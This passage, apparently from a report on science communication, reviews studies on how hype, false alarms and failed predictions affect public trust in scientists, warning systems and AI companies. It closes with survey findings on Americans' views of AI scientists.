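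Exaggeration alone seems to do less harm to a speaker's reputation. In *The hype effect*, 622 people in the United States watched videos about self-driving cars or finance, and the amount of hype in the videos had little direct effect on how credible they found the scientists. Nobody told them that the hyped version was wrong, so the study tested the effect of grand language but not of failed claims. In *Trusting but forgetting impressive science*, Pfänder, de Rouilhan and Mercier found that impressive results made people trust scientists more, and that the trust lasted after they had forgotten the results. If a grand AI claim works in the same way, it could leave people with a good impression of the company that a later correction does not change.

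Warning systems provide better evidence about repeated failure. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* summarises studies in which frequent false alarms made operators trust an alarm less and respond to it more slowly. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* describes the same effect in volcano warnings, and adds that it is strongest when people treat each warning as a yes-or-no prediction. Failing to warn of a real eruption can also destroy trust. Being open about uncertainty can help preserve credibility.

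The comparison with AI is imperfect because everyone soon finds out whether a volcano has erupted. A prediction that AI will write 90% of code by a certain date can fail just as visibly, but a claim that a model understands biology rarely does, so its maker may face no consequences for being wrong. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that trust in chatbots fell only after people learned that the answers were wrong.

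Americans have a lower opinion of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, according to *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists*, which used survey data from 2023 to 2025. The main reason was a belief that AI research is causing unintended consequences, which is a complaint about the technology's effects more than about broken promises.
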